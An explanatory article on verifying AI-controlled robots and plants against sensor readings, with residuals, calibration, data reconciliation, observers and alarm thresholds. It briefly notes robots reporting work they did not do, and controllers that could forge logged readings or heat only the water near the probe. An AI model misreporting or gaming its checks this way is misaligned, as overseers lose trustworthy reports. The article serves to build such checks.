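# Checking AI-controlled robots and chemical plants against sensor readings

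## What a sensor reading says about a physical outcome

AI systems now drive robot arms, run laboratory equipment and write code for industrial controllers. When such a system finishes a job, it leaves a record that the job is done, such as a sentence, a completed command or a score. That record comes from the system being checked. Sensors on the machine separately record motion, temperature, vibration and energy use, and an engineer can compare the two records.

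Checking an AI agent's work is easier in software than in a physical system. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) survey agents that write programs for robots, laboratories and industrial controllers in *When the World Is the Test Suite*. They point out that a software project usually comes with its own tests, which are repeatable and take little effort to run. For a physical task, someone has to build the check, every trial takes time on a machine or in a simulator, and the check itself can be wrong. A software agent can often read its program's variables directly, but an agent acting on a physical system mostly has to infer what happened from sensors. How far those sensors can be relied on depends on how they produce their readings, as the example of a tank of hot water shows.

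### Once round the control loop

In this example, a closed tank holds 200 litres of water. A 3-kilowatt electric heater sits a little above the floor, and a thermometer sits in the wall halfway up. The owners want their tap water to be free of harmful bacteria, so they have decided that the tank must reach 60 °C. This is the setpoint, the temperature the controller has to maintain.

The controller compares the latest reading, say 42 °C, with the setpoint and sends a command: heater on. A relay closes and current flows through the heating element. Relay and heater together are the actuator, the device that turns a command into physical action. The water is the plant, a word that engineers use for any physical system under control, from one robot to a whole factory unit. It warms at a rate of

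dT/dt = (P − L) / (m c),

where P is the heater's power, L the heat that leaks out through the walls, m the mass of the water and c its specific heat. With no leakage, 3 kilowatts warm 200 litres by 1 °C in a little under five minutes, so the climb from 15 °C to 60 °C takes about three and a half hours. Meanwhile the thermometer warms along with the water, its electronics produce a new number, and that number goes back to the controller for the next comparison. At 60 °C the command changes to "off".

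This return path is feedback. *Physical AI* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, defines its subject as artificial systems that perceive, model and act on the physical world through continuous feedback.

The last stage, from the water to the reading, has several steps. The International Organization of Legal Metrology's *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2012), the standard dictionary of measurement science, uses "sensor" only for the part of an instrument that the thing being measured affects directly. In a platinum thermometer, that part is a coil of wire whose electrical resistance rises with temperature. Wires, an amplifier and a conversion from ohms to degrees lie between the coil and the reading on the display.

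The reading also lags behind the actual temperature. A thermometer in a metal sleeve needs time to reach the temperature of the water. The vocabulary's term for this delay is step response time, which is how long the reading takes, after an abrupt change, to settle within stated limits around its final value. A reading taken sooner falls between the old temperature and the new one.

### Command, action, state, reading, outcome

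Five things in this loop are easy to confuse. The table lists them for the tank and for a robot told to put a moka pot on a stove, which is Li and colleagues' running example.

| | Water tank | Robot and moka pot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Command | "Heater on" | "Close the gripper" |
| Action | Current flows through the heating element | The fingers close |
| State | The temperature of the water at every height | The positions and speeds of arm and pot |
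| Reading | The number from the thermometer | Finger position, motor current, camera image |
| Outcome | Safe water at the tap | The pot upright and stable on the burner |

A correct command can fail to produce the right action, and the right action can fail to produce the right physical state. If the contacts in the heater's relay have burnt away, the log shows a correct command from midnight onwards, but no current flows. If the heater draws its full 3 kilowatts all night but somebody has left a hot tap running, cold water keeps replacing the hot and the tank stays lukewarm.

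Next, suppose the whole tank is at 60 °C, but a connection in the thermometer's wiring has corroded. Corrosion adds resistance, which the electronics convert into a higher temperature reading. For the common 100-ohm platinum coil, an extra 1.5 ohms adds about four degrees, so the display shows 64 °C. Finally, suppose the wiring has been repaired and the thermometer correctly shows 60 °C. The owners still don't have what they wanted, because bacteria are growing in the long, unheated pipe between the tank and the tap.

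Errors of this sort can also occur without any harm to the water. The thermometer may be off by four degrees while the tap water is good, and a check that relies on it may then raise a false alarm.

Li and colleagues open with a simulated robot that has to move a moka pot to a burner. Its gripper closes on empty air beside the handle, so the pot never moves, although the command and the action were both fine. Even a successful lift would not show that the pot had reached the burner. They cite CodeActionBench, a benchmark that scores the motion and the task separately because a robot can complete the motion it was ordered to make without completing the task.

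A controller's statement that it has finished could be based on any of the five. "Tank heated to 60 °C" may mean that the heater command was sent, that the thermometer read 60 °C, or only that the script reached its last line. The difference matters because robots have reported work they did not do.

Many outcomes are also not quantities. OIML's vocabulary restricts measurement to properties that have a magnitude, such as temperature or length, and "safe to drink" and "stands properly on the burner" have none. Somebody has to choose quantities and limits to represent the outcome, as the owners did when they picked 60 °C, and sensors cannot show that the choice was a good one.

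### Three kinds of AI controller

An AI controller is a learned system or a language model that chooses commands or setpoints, whereas an ordinary thermostat follows a rule that a person wrote. Three kinds of AI controller are relevant here.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. Its product is a policy, a function that takes in the latest readings and gives out a command. For the tank, a designer might score every minute of operation with

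reward = −(T − 60)² − λE,

where T is the thermometer's reading, E the electricity used in that minute and λ a price that sets how much energy matters against warmth. Training software runs the policy over and over, often in simulation, and alters it so that the total reward goes up. Note that T in the formula is the reading. The temperature of the water enters only through it. Sometimes the designer is itself a language model: in Eureka, one of the systems that Li and colleagues describe, a model writes the reward as code, and the software trains a policy on each candidate reward to find out how good it is.

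A language model can also control the plant more directly, by setting targets or calling tools. Li and colleagues describe a "typed tool call" as one structured request per turn, after which the model sees the result and picks its next request. With the tank, the model might request a setpoint of 60 °C, leave the switching to an ordinary thermostat, and get back the text "setpoint accepted". This confirms only that the command was accepted, so the model has to make another call to fetch a reading if it is to learn anything about the water. Alternatively, the model can write a whole program in advance that queries the sensors as it runs.

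The moka pot task instead requires a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into robot motions, usually called a vision-language-action model. Designers also combine different kinds of system. For instance, a language model can plan the job and call a vision-language-action model for each movement.

AI controllers differ in what record they produce of their work. A language model produces a written description. A reinforcement-learning policy produces no text, so its record is the reward it collected, which often comes from the same sensor readings used to check it. A vision-language-action model outputs motions and stops, so a separate success judge has to decide whether the task was done, for example whether the pot is on the stove. The judge may be a rule, another model or a person.

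### Ground truth and measured values

In machine learning, "ground truth" usually means a dataset. *Position* (2026), a paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, describes the common meaning as datasets that people view as holding the true values of some concept and use to train and evaluate models. It argues that every such dataset results from human decisions that could have been different, and so it uses the plural "ground truths". *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth* (2025) distinguishes ground truth as an external fact from a purely operational sense, in which ground truth is whatever labels the labellers assign.

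*Approaching Peak Ground Truth* (2023) argues against calling labels "ground truth" at all. Even trained biomedical experts make random and systematic errors when they annotate data, so the paper calls their work "reference labels". Beyond a certain point, a model that matches the labels more closely performs worse in the real world, because it has begun to fit the annotators' mistakes. The same could presumably happen to a model trained on readings from a faulty thermometer.

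Roboticists also use "ground truth" for the exact position of every object in a simulator's memory. The term is accurate there, at least about the simulated world. Li and colleagues note that exact state of this kind is not available on hardware. On a real machine the nearest substitute is a set of readings, and calling them "ground truth" means that they serve as the reference against which somebody judges a claim.

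OIML's vocabulary defines a "true quantity value" but notes that in practice nobody can know it, so a measurement yields an estimate. According to JCGM (2008), the main guide to measurement uncertainty, from a joint committee of eight international organisations, a result is complete only when it includes a statement of its uncertainty. Some doubt remains even after the experimenter has corrected for every known error. A complete result for the tank would therefore be, say, 60.4 °C with a standard uncertainty of 0.5 °C, rather than just "60 °C". The standard uncertainty is the standard deviation of the values that one could reasonably assign to the temperature.

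Some of the uncertainty in a reading comes from how the measured quantity is defined. "The temperature of the tank" has no single value if the water below the heater is cooler than the water above it, and no thermometer can resolve that ambiguity. The remedy is to define the quantity as precisely as the purpose requires. In JCGM's example, giving the length of a one-metre steel bar to the micrometre requires stating the temperature and air pressure, because both affect the bar's length, but giving it to the millimetre does not.

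Metrologists still disagree about how to define uncertainty. Under the current definition, it is a number that describes the spread of plausible values. In 2025 JCGM's working groups proposed to call it "doubt about the value of the measurand that remains after making a measurement", where the measurand is the quantity one intends to measure. OIML's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023) already explains uncertainty in nearly those words. About 900 people joined a webinar on the change, and some 450 gave an opinion. Two thirds of them were in favour, though half also wanted more justification. The minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) record that the draft of the next vocabulary still had the current definition when it went to a vote. The choice matters little here, since a measured value is uncertain under either definition.

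### Random error, bias, calibration and drift

A simple model of a reading is

reading = true value + systematic error + random error.

Across repeated measurements, random error varies unpredictably, while systematic error stays constant or varies predictably. Strictly, "bias" is an estimate of the systematic error, but engineers often use the word for the error itself.

Averaging more readings reduces random error but not a constant offset. If the random error has a standard deviation of 0.3 °C and successive errors are independent, the average of 100 readings has a random error of only about 0.03 °C. But if the thermometer reads 4 °C high, averaging any number of readings leaves that offset in place, so a steady reading is not evidence of a correct one.

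Technicians find a sensor's systematic error by calibrating it. To calibrate a thermometer, a technician puts it in a stirred bath next to a reference instrument of known uncertainty, records both readings at several temperatures, and derives a rule for converting future readings to temperatures. The OIML vocabulary distinguishes calibration from adjustment, which means altering the instrument so that it shows the right value. An adjusted instrument usually has to be calibrated again. The reference instrument must also have been calibrated against something better, and uncertainty grows with each link in this chain of calibrations. According to the vocabulary, a complete chain does not guarantee that the uncertainty is small enough for the job or that nobody made a mistake.

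A calibration also becomes less accurate as the instrument drifts. Drift is a change in the reading over time that comes from the instrument rather than from what it measures. If the error at 60 °C was half a degree on calibration day and corrosion increases it to four degrees over a year, the old correction still removes only half a degree, leaving an error of three and a half degrees.

### The case for trusting readings

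Why should a number with all these defects count for more than the controller's word? The argument has three premises:

1. The plant causes the readings.
2. The controller did not write them.
3. They are accurate enough to tell success from failure.

If all three hold, a reading provides evidence that the controller's statement does not. In an invented example, the tank reaches its temperature on 80% of nights, and the controller announces success every morning regardless. The announcement carries no information, so the owners still have only an 80% probability that the tank got hot enough. They then add a temperature check that passes on 95% of the nights when the tank reaches its temperature and 5% of the nights when it doesn't. The probability that the tank got hot enough is almost 99% after a pass and about 17% after a fail.

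A sensor reading can have causes other than the state of the plant. A broken wire can leave the last value on the screen, some software fills gaps with a default value, and an intruder can replay yesterday's data. A thermometer that has slipped out of its sleeve measures the air temperature in the boiler room. If a reading would have been the same on a good night and a bad one, the owners' estimate stays at 80%.

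Sensor readings have an advantage over checks that the controller writes itself, because the controller does not write the readings. Li and colleagues warn that when one model writes both a program and the check on it, the two can agree even though both rest on a misreading of the task. But a controller with access to the data log could write the readings too. It can also influence them without touching the log, by warming little more than the water around the probe. In a closed loop, the controller always influences the reading, because its job is to bring the reading to the setpoint. If the setpoint is 60 °C and the thermometer reads four degrees high, the controller switches the heater off when the water is at 56 °C and the display shows 60 °C. The match between the reading and the setpoint shows that the loop is working, but it is poor evidence of the water's temperature. A second thermometer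 that the controller does not use would give better evidence.

Whether a reading is accurate enough depends on how much the measured quantity differs between success and failure. For the result of 60.4 °C, with its standard uncertainty of 0.5 °C, the chance that the water is really below 60 °C is about one in five, assuming normally distributed errors. To reduce that chance to roughly 2%, the owners would have to require a measured 61 °C. If failure meant a tank at 20 °C, the same thermometer would easily be accurate enough. It still couldn't detect the cold stretch of pipe, for which the owners would need a sensor near the tap or a laboratory test of the water.

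## How a check is computed from readings

To turn a reading into a check, an engineer works out what the reading ought to be and subtracts. The difference is the residual:

residual = reading − expected value.

A residual, the difference between a reading and its expected value, that is much larger than the sensor's usual error means something is wrong with the plant, the sensor or the expected value. The expected value can be a fixed limit, the reading of a second sensor, a sum over flows of mass or energy, or a forecast from a model of the plant. None of these relies on the AI controller's reports about its own work, although a forecast uses the commands the controller sent.

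### Limits and duplicate sensors

Limit checks are the simplest. Water in an open tank can't reach 130 °C, so a thermometer that reads 130 °C is broken. Limits can also apply to the rate of change. The heater in the closed tank takes almost five minutes to warm the water by one degree, so a display that rises four degrees in one minute is not showing the water's actual temperature.

Too little change is also suspicious. Greg Stanley and Associates' *A Guide to Data Reconciliation* describes two signs of a stuck sensor. The first is a standard deviation near zero in the raw values, which suggests that the sensor has frozen because real readings always jitter a little. The second is a controller output that goes to its maximum or minimum. Many controllers have integral action, which keeps moving the output for as long as the reading differs from the setpoint, so a frozen reading drives the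 output to one of these limits. If the output reaches a limit while the reading still shows normal noise, a stuck valve is the more likely cause.

A limit check does not catch the corroded thermometer's four-degree error, because 60 °C and 64 °C are both plausible. A second thermometer can. If each has a standard error of 0.5 °C and the errors are independent, their difference has a standard error of

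√(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.7 °C,

and a difference of four degrees is nearly six times that. One of the thermometers is wrong, but the difference doesn't show which. With a third thermometer the engineer can take the majority, as long as no two are wrong in the same way. Three thermometers that a technician calibrated against the same faulty reference will agree on the wrong temperature, which is a common-cause failure.

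Duplicate sensors are one form of redundancy. Stanley defines a measurement as redundant if removing it causes no loss of observability, meaning that the remaining readings are still enough to work out the plant's state. A plant often has this kind of redundancy without duplicate sensors, because physical laws connect the quantities its sensors measure.

### An energy balance for the tank

The most useful of these laws are the conservation of mass and energy. Tamhane and Mah (1985), in *Data Reconciliation and Gross Error Detection in Chemical Process Networks*, write the balance for each part of a plant in a steady state as

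input − output + generation − depletion = 0.

The generation and depletion terms account for chemical reactions. In ammonia synthesis, for example, each molecule of nitrogen reacts with three of hydrogen to form two of ammonia, so the amounts consumed and produced must stay in that ratio. If the plant is not steady, the right-hand side is the rate at which material or energy accumulates.

Suppose now that water runs through the tank continuously and that a bigger heater warms it on the way. The flow meter reads 0.5 kg/s, the inlet thermometer 20 °C, the outlet thermometer 35 °C and the heater's power meter 42 kW. An AI controller that reports "outlet at 35 °C, heater at 42 kW" is repeating the display correctly. The balance tests whether these numbers are compatible with each other. The specific heat of water is 4.18 kJ per kilogram and degree, so the water gains

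0.5 × 4.18 × (35 − 20) = 31.35 kW.

The heater apparently supplies 42 kW, which leaves a residual of 10.65 kW.

Could ordinary sensor error explain it? Let the flow meter have a standard error of 2% (0.01 kg/s), each thermometer 0.5 °C and the power meter 1% (0.42 kW). To find the effect of each error on the residual, multiply it by how strongly the residual depends on that reading:

- flow: 0.01 × 4.18 × 15 ≈ 0.63 kW
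- each thermometer: 0.5 × 0.5 × 4.18 ≈ 1.05 kW
- power: 0.42 kW

Independent errors add as squares, so the residual has a standard error of

√(0.63² + 1.05² + 1.05² + 0.42²) ≈ 1.7 kW.

The gap is more than six times as large. Most of the uncertainty comes from the thermometers, so a better power meter would hardly make the check more precise.

Ordinary error is therefore out, but at least six explanations still fit.

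| Explanation | What would have to be true | Reading that would test it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heat loss | 10.65 kW escapes on the way to the outlet | Heat flow through the tank wall |
| Wrong flow reading | The flow is 0.67 kg/s | Time to fill a 10-litre bucket: 15 seconds instead of 20 |
| Biased outlet thermometer | The water leaves at 40.1 °C | A second thermometer at the outlet |
| Biased inlet thermometer | The water enters at 14.9 °C | A second thermometer at the inlet |
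| Wrong power reading | The heater supplies 31.35 kW | A second power meter |
| Tank still warming up | The water warms by 0.76 °C a minute | The same outlet thermometer a few minutes later |

A rough calculation helps to rank them. A tank of this size has about 2 m² of surface, and bare metal in still air loses around 10 watts per square metre for each degree above room temperature. At 15 degrees above the room, the tank would lose about 0.3 kW through its walls. That is too little to account for 10.65 kW, so if heat is escaping, it must have another route, such as a second pipe coil connected to a different circuit.

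The owners can also test both thermometers without buying anything. They switch off the heater and let cold water run until the tank is at the inlet temperature. The two thermometers should then agree, but a constant five-degree bias in either one would still show up as a five-degree difference. If they agree, the next step is to time the flow into the bucket. Ten litres in 15 seconds would mean the flow meter is faulty, while ten litres in 20 seconds would leave the power meter or a hidden heat loss as possible causes.

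### Predicting the next reading

The balance above works for a tank that has settled. To check a plant while its temperatures are changing, an engineer can run a model alongside it, feed the model the same commands, and compare its forecast with each new reading. An observer is a model that also uses the residual to correct itself. Each step consists of four calculations:

predicted state: x⁻ = A x + B u

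predicted reading: y = H x⁻

residual: r = z − y

corrected state: x⁺ = x⁻ + K r

Here x is the previous estimate of the state, u the command and z the actual reading. A describes how the plant changes by itself, B how it responds to commands, and H how the state determines the reading. The gain K sets how much the residual corrects the estimate.

In a Luenberger observer, the engineer chooses a fixed K. Yee Wei Law points out in lecture notes for the University of South Australia that such an observer is susceptible to measurement noise. The usual remedy is the filter that Kalman (1960), in *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems*, introduced, which calculates the gain from the uncertainties. In the form that Welch and Bishop (2004), in *An Introduction to the Kalman Filter*, give,

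K = P⁻Hᵀ (H P⁻Hᵀ + R)⁻¹,

where P⁻ is the variance of the error in the prediction and R the variance of the error in the reading. For a single temperature that the thermometer measures directly, this reduces to K = P⁻ / (P⁻ + R). With a nearly perfect sensor, R is close to zero and K close to one, so the estimate follows the reading. With a nearly perfect model, K is close to zero and the estimate follows the forecast. The filter is optimal for a linear plant if the errors are random and independent from one moment to the next.

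For the tank with running water, take a model that assumes thorough mixing and no heat loss. At 42 kW and 0.5 kg/s its temperature settles at 40.1 °C, and each minute it closes 14% of the remaining gap:

x⁻ = 40.1 − 0.86 × (40.1 − x).

The initial estimate is 35.0 °C. The forecast for the next minute is 35.7 °C, but the thermometer still reads 35.0 °C, so the residual is −0.7 °C. If the forecast and the reading both have a standard error of 0.5 °C, K is one half and the corrected estimate is about 35.4 °C. The next forecast is 36.0 °C and the thermometer still reads 35.0 °C, so the residual is −1.0 °C. After a few more minutes, the residual settles at about −1.25 °C.

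The residual of −1.25 °C is much smaller than the 5.1 °C difference between the model's final temperature and the thermometer, because the observer removes most of the discrepancy by correcting its estimate every minute. With K = 0.9 the residual would settle at only −0.8 °C, and with no correction it would reach −5.1 °C. A gain that gives a smooth, accurate estimate when nothing is wrong can therefore hide much of a lasting fault. The residual of −1.25 °C is 1.8 times its standard error of 0.7 °C. A single reading that far out is not unusual, but a long run of them would deserve attention.

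One way to deal with this is to include the fault in the state. Greg Stanley and Richard Mah combined a Kalman filter with mass and energy balances so that the filter also estimated sensor biases and slowly changing properties such as heat-transfer coefficients. They distinguished temporal redundancy, the information in repeated readings, from spatial redundancy, the information in several readings connected by equations. Some robot arms also use an observer. It predicts the arm's momentum, and a large residual indicates a collision.

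### Data reconciliation

In a plant with hundreds of meters, no balance ever closes exactly, and somebody has to decide which set of numbers to believe. Data reconciliation finds the set that obeys all the balances while departing as little as possible from the readings, with the largest adjustments going to the least accurate meters. Narasimhan and Bhatt (2015), in *Deconstructing Principal Component Analysis Using a Data Reconciliation Perspective*, give the solution for linear balances as

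x̂ = y − Σ Aᵀ (A Σ Aᵀ)⁻¹ A y,

where y is the list of readings, Σ contains the variances of their errors, and A now holds the balance equations.

Take a pipe that splits in two. The inflow meter reads 100, the outflow meters read 61 and 42, and each has a standard error of 1. The balance is inflow − outflow 1 − outflow 2 = 0, so A is the row (1, −1, −1). The readings miss it by

100 − 61 − 42 = −3.

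All three meters are equally accurate, so each takes a third of the correction. The inflow goes up by 1 and each outflow goes down by 1, giving 101, 60 and 41. If the errors are random, each adjusted value has a standard error of about 0.82 instead of 1.

Narasimhan and Bhatt tested the method on a simulated process with six flows and four balances. With all six flows metered, reconciliation reduced the errors over 1,000 samples by between 28% and 61%, depending on the flow. They then kept only three of the meters. They could still calculate the three unmetered flows from the balances, but one of the remaining meters was no longer redundant, so reconciliation left its reading unchanged and a bias in it would produce no residual. The number of sensors in a plant is therefore a poor guide to how well they check each other.

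Reconciliation assumes there are no gross errors, which are errors too large for the stated uncertainty, such as those from a failed meter or an unknown leak. If there is one, the adjusted values can be worse than the raw ones, as Greg Stanley and Associates warn. Suppose the true inflow is 100, the true outflows are 58 and 42, and the first outflow meter reads 6 too high. The readings are then 100, 64 and 42, and reconciliation changes them to 102, 62 and 40. The error in the first outflow falls from 6 to 4, but the other two values, which were correct, are now each off by 2.

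So the plant needs a test for gross errors. With one balance, the test divides the imbalance by its standard error. Three independent errors of 1 give the imbalance a standard error of √3 ≈ 1.73. For the readings of 100, 61 and 42, the result is

3 / 1.73 = 1.73,

which is below 1.96, the usual limit for a 5% chance of a false alarm. Ordinary error is enough to explain the imbalance. For 100, 64 and 42 the result is 6 / 1.73 = 3.46, so at least one number is badly wrong.

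The test doesn't identify the cause of the imbalance. An outflow meter may read 6 too high, the inflow meter may read 6 too low, or an unmetered pipe may be adding 6 units to the flow. Testing each meter separately, by dividing its adjustment by the standard error of that adjustment, doesn't identify the cause either. With one balance, every adjustment is a multiple of the same imbalance, so all three results are 3.46. Tamhane and Mah show that the results are equal whatever the readings and however accurate the individual meters. In their example with four streams and one total mass balance, the statistic is 0.625 for every stream.

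More balances help if they involve the meters in different proportions. Tamhane and Mah took the same four streams and added the known composition of each, which gave them separate balances for three chemical components. The statistics for the four meters became 1.08, 2.73, 2.62 and 0.13, against a limit of 2.49, so the second and third meters were suspect. (The limit is higher than 1.96 because running four tests gives four chances of a false alarm.) Testing each balance separately found nothing wrong in the same data, because the errors in those two meters nearly cancelled.

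Even with many balances, some pairs of meters remain indistinguishable. In Tamhane and Mah's ammonia plant, the hydrogen readings for the fresh feed and for the unreacted gas leaving the separator had the same statistic, 3.92. Discarding either reading made the rest consistent. But discarding the separator reading gave negative calculated hydrogen flows in five streams, which is impossible, while discarding the feed reading gave sensible values throughout. The engineer could identify the feed meter as the suspect only by checking whether the calculated flows made physical sense.

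### Thresholds, false alarms and delay

The last step in each of these checks is to decide how large a residual must be to count as an alarm. If the errors are normally distributed and independent, a residual will exceed three standard errors in either direction about once in 370 checks even when there is no fault, according to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook. At that threshold, a computer that checks a healthy sensor every second, or 86,400 times a day, produces about 233 false alarms daily.

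Widening the limit to 4.39 standard errors reduces false alarms to one a day, but small faults then take much longer to detect. If a fault shifts the residual by one standard error, the three-standard-error limit catches it after 44 seconds on average, and the wider limit after about 47 minutes.

Single-reading limits are slow because they throw away each reading before looking at the next. A cumulative-sum test instead adds up small excesses. Let zₙ be the latest residual divided by its standard error. The test for upward shifts keeps a running total

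Cₙ = max(0, Cₙ₋₁ + zₙ − k)

and raises an alarm when C exceeds a limit h. The allowance k pulls the total down at every step, so it stays near zero when all is well, and the reset to zero prevents a good week from hiding a bad day. A mirror-image total watches for downward shifts. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a university lecture, notes that setting k to half the shift one wants to find gives the shortest delay for that shift at any given rate of false alarms.

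With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the two-sided test finds a shift of one standard error after about 10 checks instead of 44, and it also has slightly fewer false alarms. To choose h for a different rate, Bourazas gives an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund. The average number of checks between false alarms in one direction is

(e^(2kb) − 2kb − 1) / (2k²), with b = h + 1.166.

The interval between false alarms grows exponentially with h, while the delay in detecting a real shift grows only in proportion to h. The same formula gives both, with k replaced by k minus the shift when calculating the delay. The table shows these effects for one check a second.

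| Test | False alarms a day | Average delay for a shift of one standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single reading, limit 3 | 233 | 44 seconds |
| Single reading, limit 4.39 | 1 | 47 minutes |
| Cumulative sum, h = 5 | 186 | 10 seconds |
| Cumulative sum, h = 10.2 | 1 | 21 seconds |

A three-standard-error limit detects large, sudden faults faster than the cumulative sum does, but it is slower for smaller faults, so plants often run both tests together. For a shift of three standard errors, the limit takes 2.0 checks on average, and the cumulative sum with h = 5 takes 2.6.

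A cumulative sum suits the observer's residual on the running-water tank, which settled at 1.8 standard errors below zero, with one reading a minute. After subtracting the allowance of 0.5, the downward total grows by about 1.3 a minute and passes the alarm threshold of 5 after four or five minutes. A three-standard-error limit on single readings would take about nine minutes to trigger.

Cumulative sums can also raise alarms when the average hasn't shifted. Bourazas considers a test that gives one false alarm per 200 checks. If the standard deviation of the noise doubles while the average stays the same, the test raises an alarm about every 15 checks. These alarms may still be useful, since a noisier sensor may be failing, but they don't mean that the plant itself has changed.

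The more serious problem is that all these figures assume independent errors. Second-by-second readings from a slow plant are seldom independent, because a disturbance to the temperature lasts from one reading to the next. In an example from Bourazas, each deviation carries over half of the previous one, and the average run between false alarms falls from 200 checks to 38. If successive deviations tend to alternate in sign instead, the average rises to 743 checks, and the test becomes slow to find real faults. The standard remedy is to fit a model that predicts each reading from the earlier ones and to test its residuals. An observer with a good model already does roughly this. The 233 false alarms a day are therefore best read as a figure for ideal conditions, and a plant should set its thresholds from its own records of normal operation.

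### Soft sensors and learned models

The calculations so far used equations an engineer wrote, but software can also learn the expected value from past data. A soft sensor calculates a quantity from other readings, for instance the flow of oil from pressures, temperatures and valve positions. It may use physical equations, a trained model or both, and it provides redundancy where a second instrument would be too expensive.

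*Flow Fusion* (Sjulstad, Monteiro and Grimstad, 2024) describes a check of this kind on an oil field on the Norwegian continental shelf. Each well's oil flow is estimated by a physical meter, a soft sensor that uses a flow simulator, and a machine-learning model. The system takes daily averages of the estimates, reconciles them and tests each one for gross errors. At times in April and May 2021, the simulator's estimate for one well dropped to zero although the well was open and producing. The system raised an alarm, but it flagged the two good estimates as well as the bad one.

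An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose three equally accurate estimates of one flow are 100, 100 and 90, each with a standard error of 1. Reconciliation sets the flow to their average, 96.7, so the bad estimate is 6.7 below the reconciled value and the good ones are each 3.3 above it. Divided by their own standard error of 0.82, these residuals are 8.2, 4.1 and 4.1, all well over the limit. The bad estimate has the largest residual, but a rule that rejects every estimate over the limit would reject all three. Sjulstad and colleagues therefore added further logic to single out the simulator. A simple rule of this kind rejects an estimate only if it fails the test and also shows unexpectedly low production. Once the simulator's values were removed, they no longer pulled the reconciled flow towards them.

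The three estimates are also not fully independent. Sjulstad and colleagues note that the physical meters and the simulators both depend heavily on assumed properties of the oil, gas and water. If those properties change as the reservoir empties, both estimates could shift together. The machine-learning model avoids detailed physics, but it is most precise within or near the range of its training data, and outside that range it needs new data and retraining. This limits its use as a check, because faults often take a plant into conditions it has rarely been in.

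Software can learn the balance equations from data. Narasimhan and Bhatt do this with principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the directions in which a set of measurements varies most. They use it to find the directions of least variation. If inflow minus outflow hardly changes while both flows go up and down, that combination is probably a balance. The method needs data from at least as many distinct steady states as there are variables, and the data must contain no gross errors. If a meter read 10% high throughout the training period, the learned balance would presumably include that error, and the check would then treat the meter's readings as normal.

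A model that was accurate when the engineers fitted it can also stop matching the plant. If the controller uses the same model to choose its commands, the mismatch affects both the commands and the check. *In-Situ Model Validation for Continuous Processes Using In-Network Computing* (Kunze, Scheurenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a running check for this mismatch, built on a laboratory water plant. The plant's controller uses a model to forecast the levels in several connected tanks and chooses pump and valve settings based on the forecasts. The check runs in a network switch between the controller and the plant, where it reads the messages that pass in both directions.

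A switch can do only simple arithmetic, so the check is simple. It waits until the third tank holds more than 3 litres and its outlet valve is at least 80% open, when the level should fall at a known rate. The switch subtracts the latest level from the one 20 readings earlier and compares the difference with ranges that the researchers had set for normal operation, a small deviation and a large deviation. They imitated a clogged pipe by partly closing a hand valve behind the tank. The check sorted all ten test runs correctly when the tank started with 7.5 litres, as in the runs used to set the ranges. When it started with 6.5 litres, the lower water pressure made the discharge slightly slower than the expected rate, and the check rated some normal and mildly clogged cases as more serious than they were.

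The right response to such an alarm depends on its cause, which can't be determined from the residual alone. Kunze and colleagues suggest that small deviations may require only an updated model, while large ones may require a shutdown. But updating the model can hide a gradual fault. If a pipe clogs slowly and software refits the model after each small deviation, the expected rate falls along with the real one and the residual never becomes large. To guard against this, engineers can keep the original model and compare the plant with it as well.

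## What readings cannot settle, even in theory

If two states of a plant produce the same readings, no calculation on those readings can tell them apart. Control engineers have proved when this happens, and how many faulty sensors a plant can have before its state becomes impossible to work out. Most of the proofs assume a linear plant, an exact model and sensors without random error.

### One thermometer for two furnace tubes

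In an invented example, a furnace heats oil in two tubes that carry equal flows. The streams merge, and an accurate thermometer after the junction reads 400 °C, which is the setpoint. The AI controller's report that it has reached 400 °C is therefore true. But one stream is at 390 °C and the other at 410 °C, and the hotter tube is overheating. Even a more accurate thermometer after the junction couldn't detect this, because it would give the same reading if both streams were at 400 °C, or if one were at 350 °C and the other at 450 °C.

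This furnace is not observable. A plant is observable if its readings over a period, together with the known commands, are enough to determine its state. For a linear plant, the test uses two matrices from the observer in the previous section: A, which describes how the plant changes by itself, and H, which describes how the state determines the reading. After subtracting the effect of the commands, the first reading is Hx, the second is HAx, the third is HA²x and so on, where x is the initial state. Kalman's rank condition uses the matrix formed by stacking H, HA, HA² and so on up to HAⁿ⁻¹, where n is the number of quantities in the state. The plant is observable exactly when this matrix has rank n, meaning that the readings supply n independent equations for the n unknowns. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) point out in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial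 attacks* that if the rank is lower, nobody can reconstruct the state even when every sensor is correct.

For the furnace, the state is the two stream temperatures, and H is (½, ½) because the thermometer measures their average. If both temperatures stay constant, A is the identity matrix, so HA is also (½, ½). The second reading gives the same equation as the first, so the rank is 1 instead of 2.

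Sometimes a plant's own movement supplies the missing equation. Suppose that a brief disturbance caused the imbalance and that both streams are returning to 400 °C at different speeds. After a minute the cooler stream keeps 90% of its deviation and the hotter one 80%, which puts them at 391 °C and 408 °C. HA is now (0.45, 0.40), the rank is 2, and the furnace is observable. The thermometer reads 400 °C and then 399.5 °C. Solving the two equations gives

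deviation of the cooler stream = 20 × (−0.5) − 16 × 0 = −10 °C,

which is correct. But the calculation also multiplies the errors in the readings. With a standard error of 0.5 °C in each, the result has a standard error of 0.5 × √(20² + 16²) ≈ 13 °C, which is more than the deviation itself. Kalman's condition gives only a yes or a no, and a plant that passes can still be impractical to observe.

*A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) gives a corresponding definition for nonlinear plants, in which two states are indistinguishable if the sensors return the same readings from both under every possible sequence of commands.

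### How feedback hides a fault

The hot-water thermometer that read 4 °C high showed how a controller can bring a biased reading to its setpoint and leave the water too cold. Integral action does this with any constant bias. It changes the command in proportion to the difference between the setpoint r and the reading z:

rate of change of command = k (r − z).

The loop can therefore settle only where the reading z equals the setpoint r. If the thermometer has a bias b, then z = T + b, and the true temperature settles at T = r − b. *Physical AI* states that the loop must be stable and the actuator strong enough for the difference between reading and setpoint to disappear.

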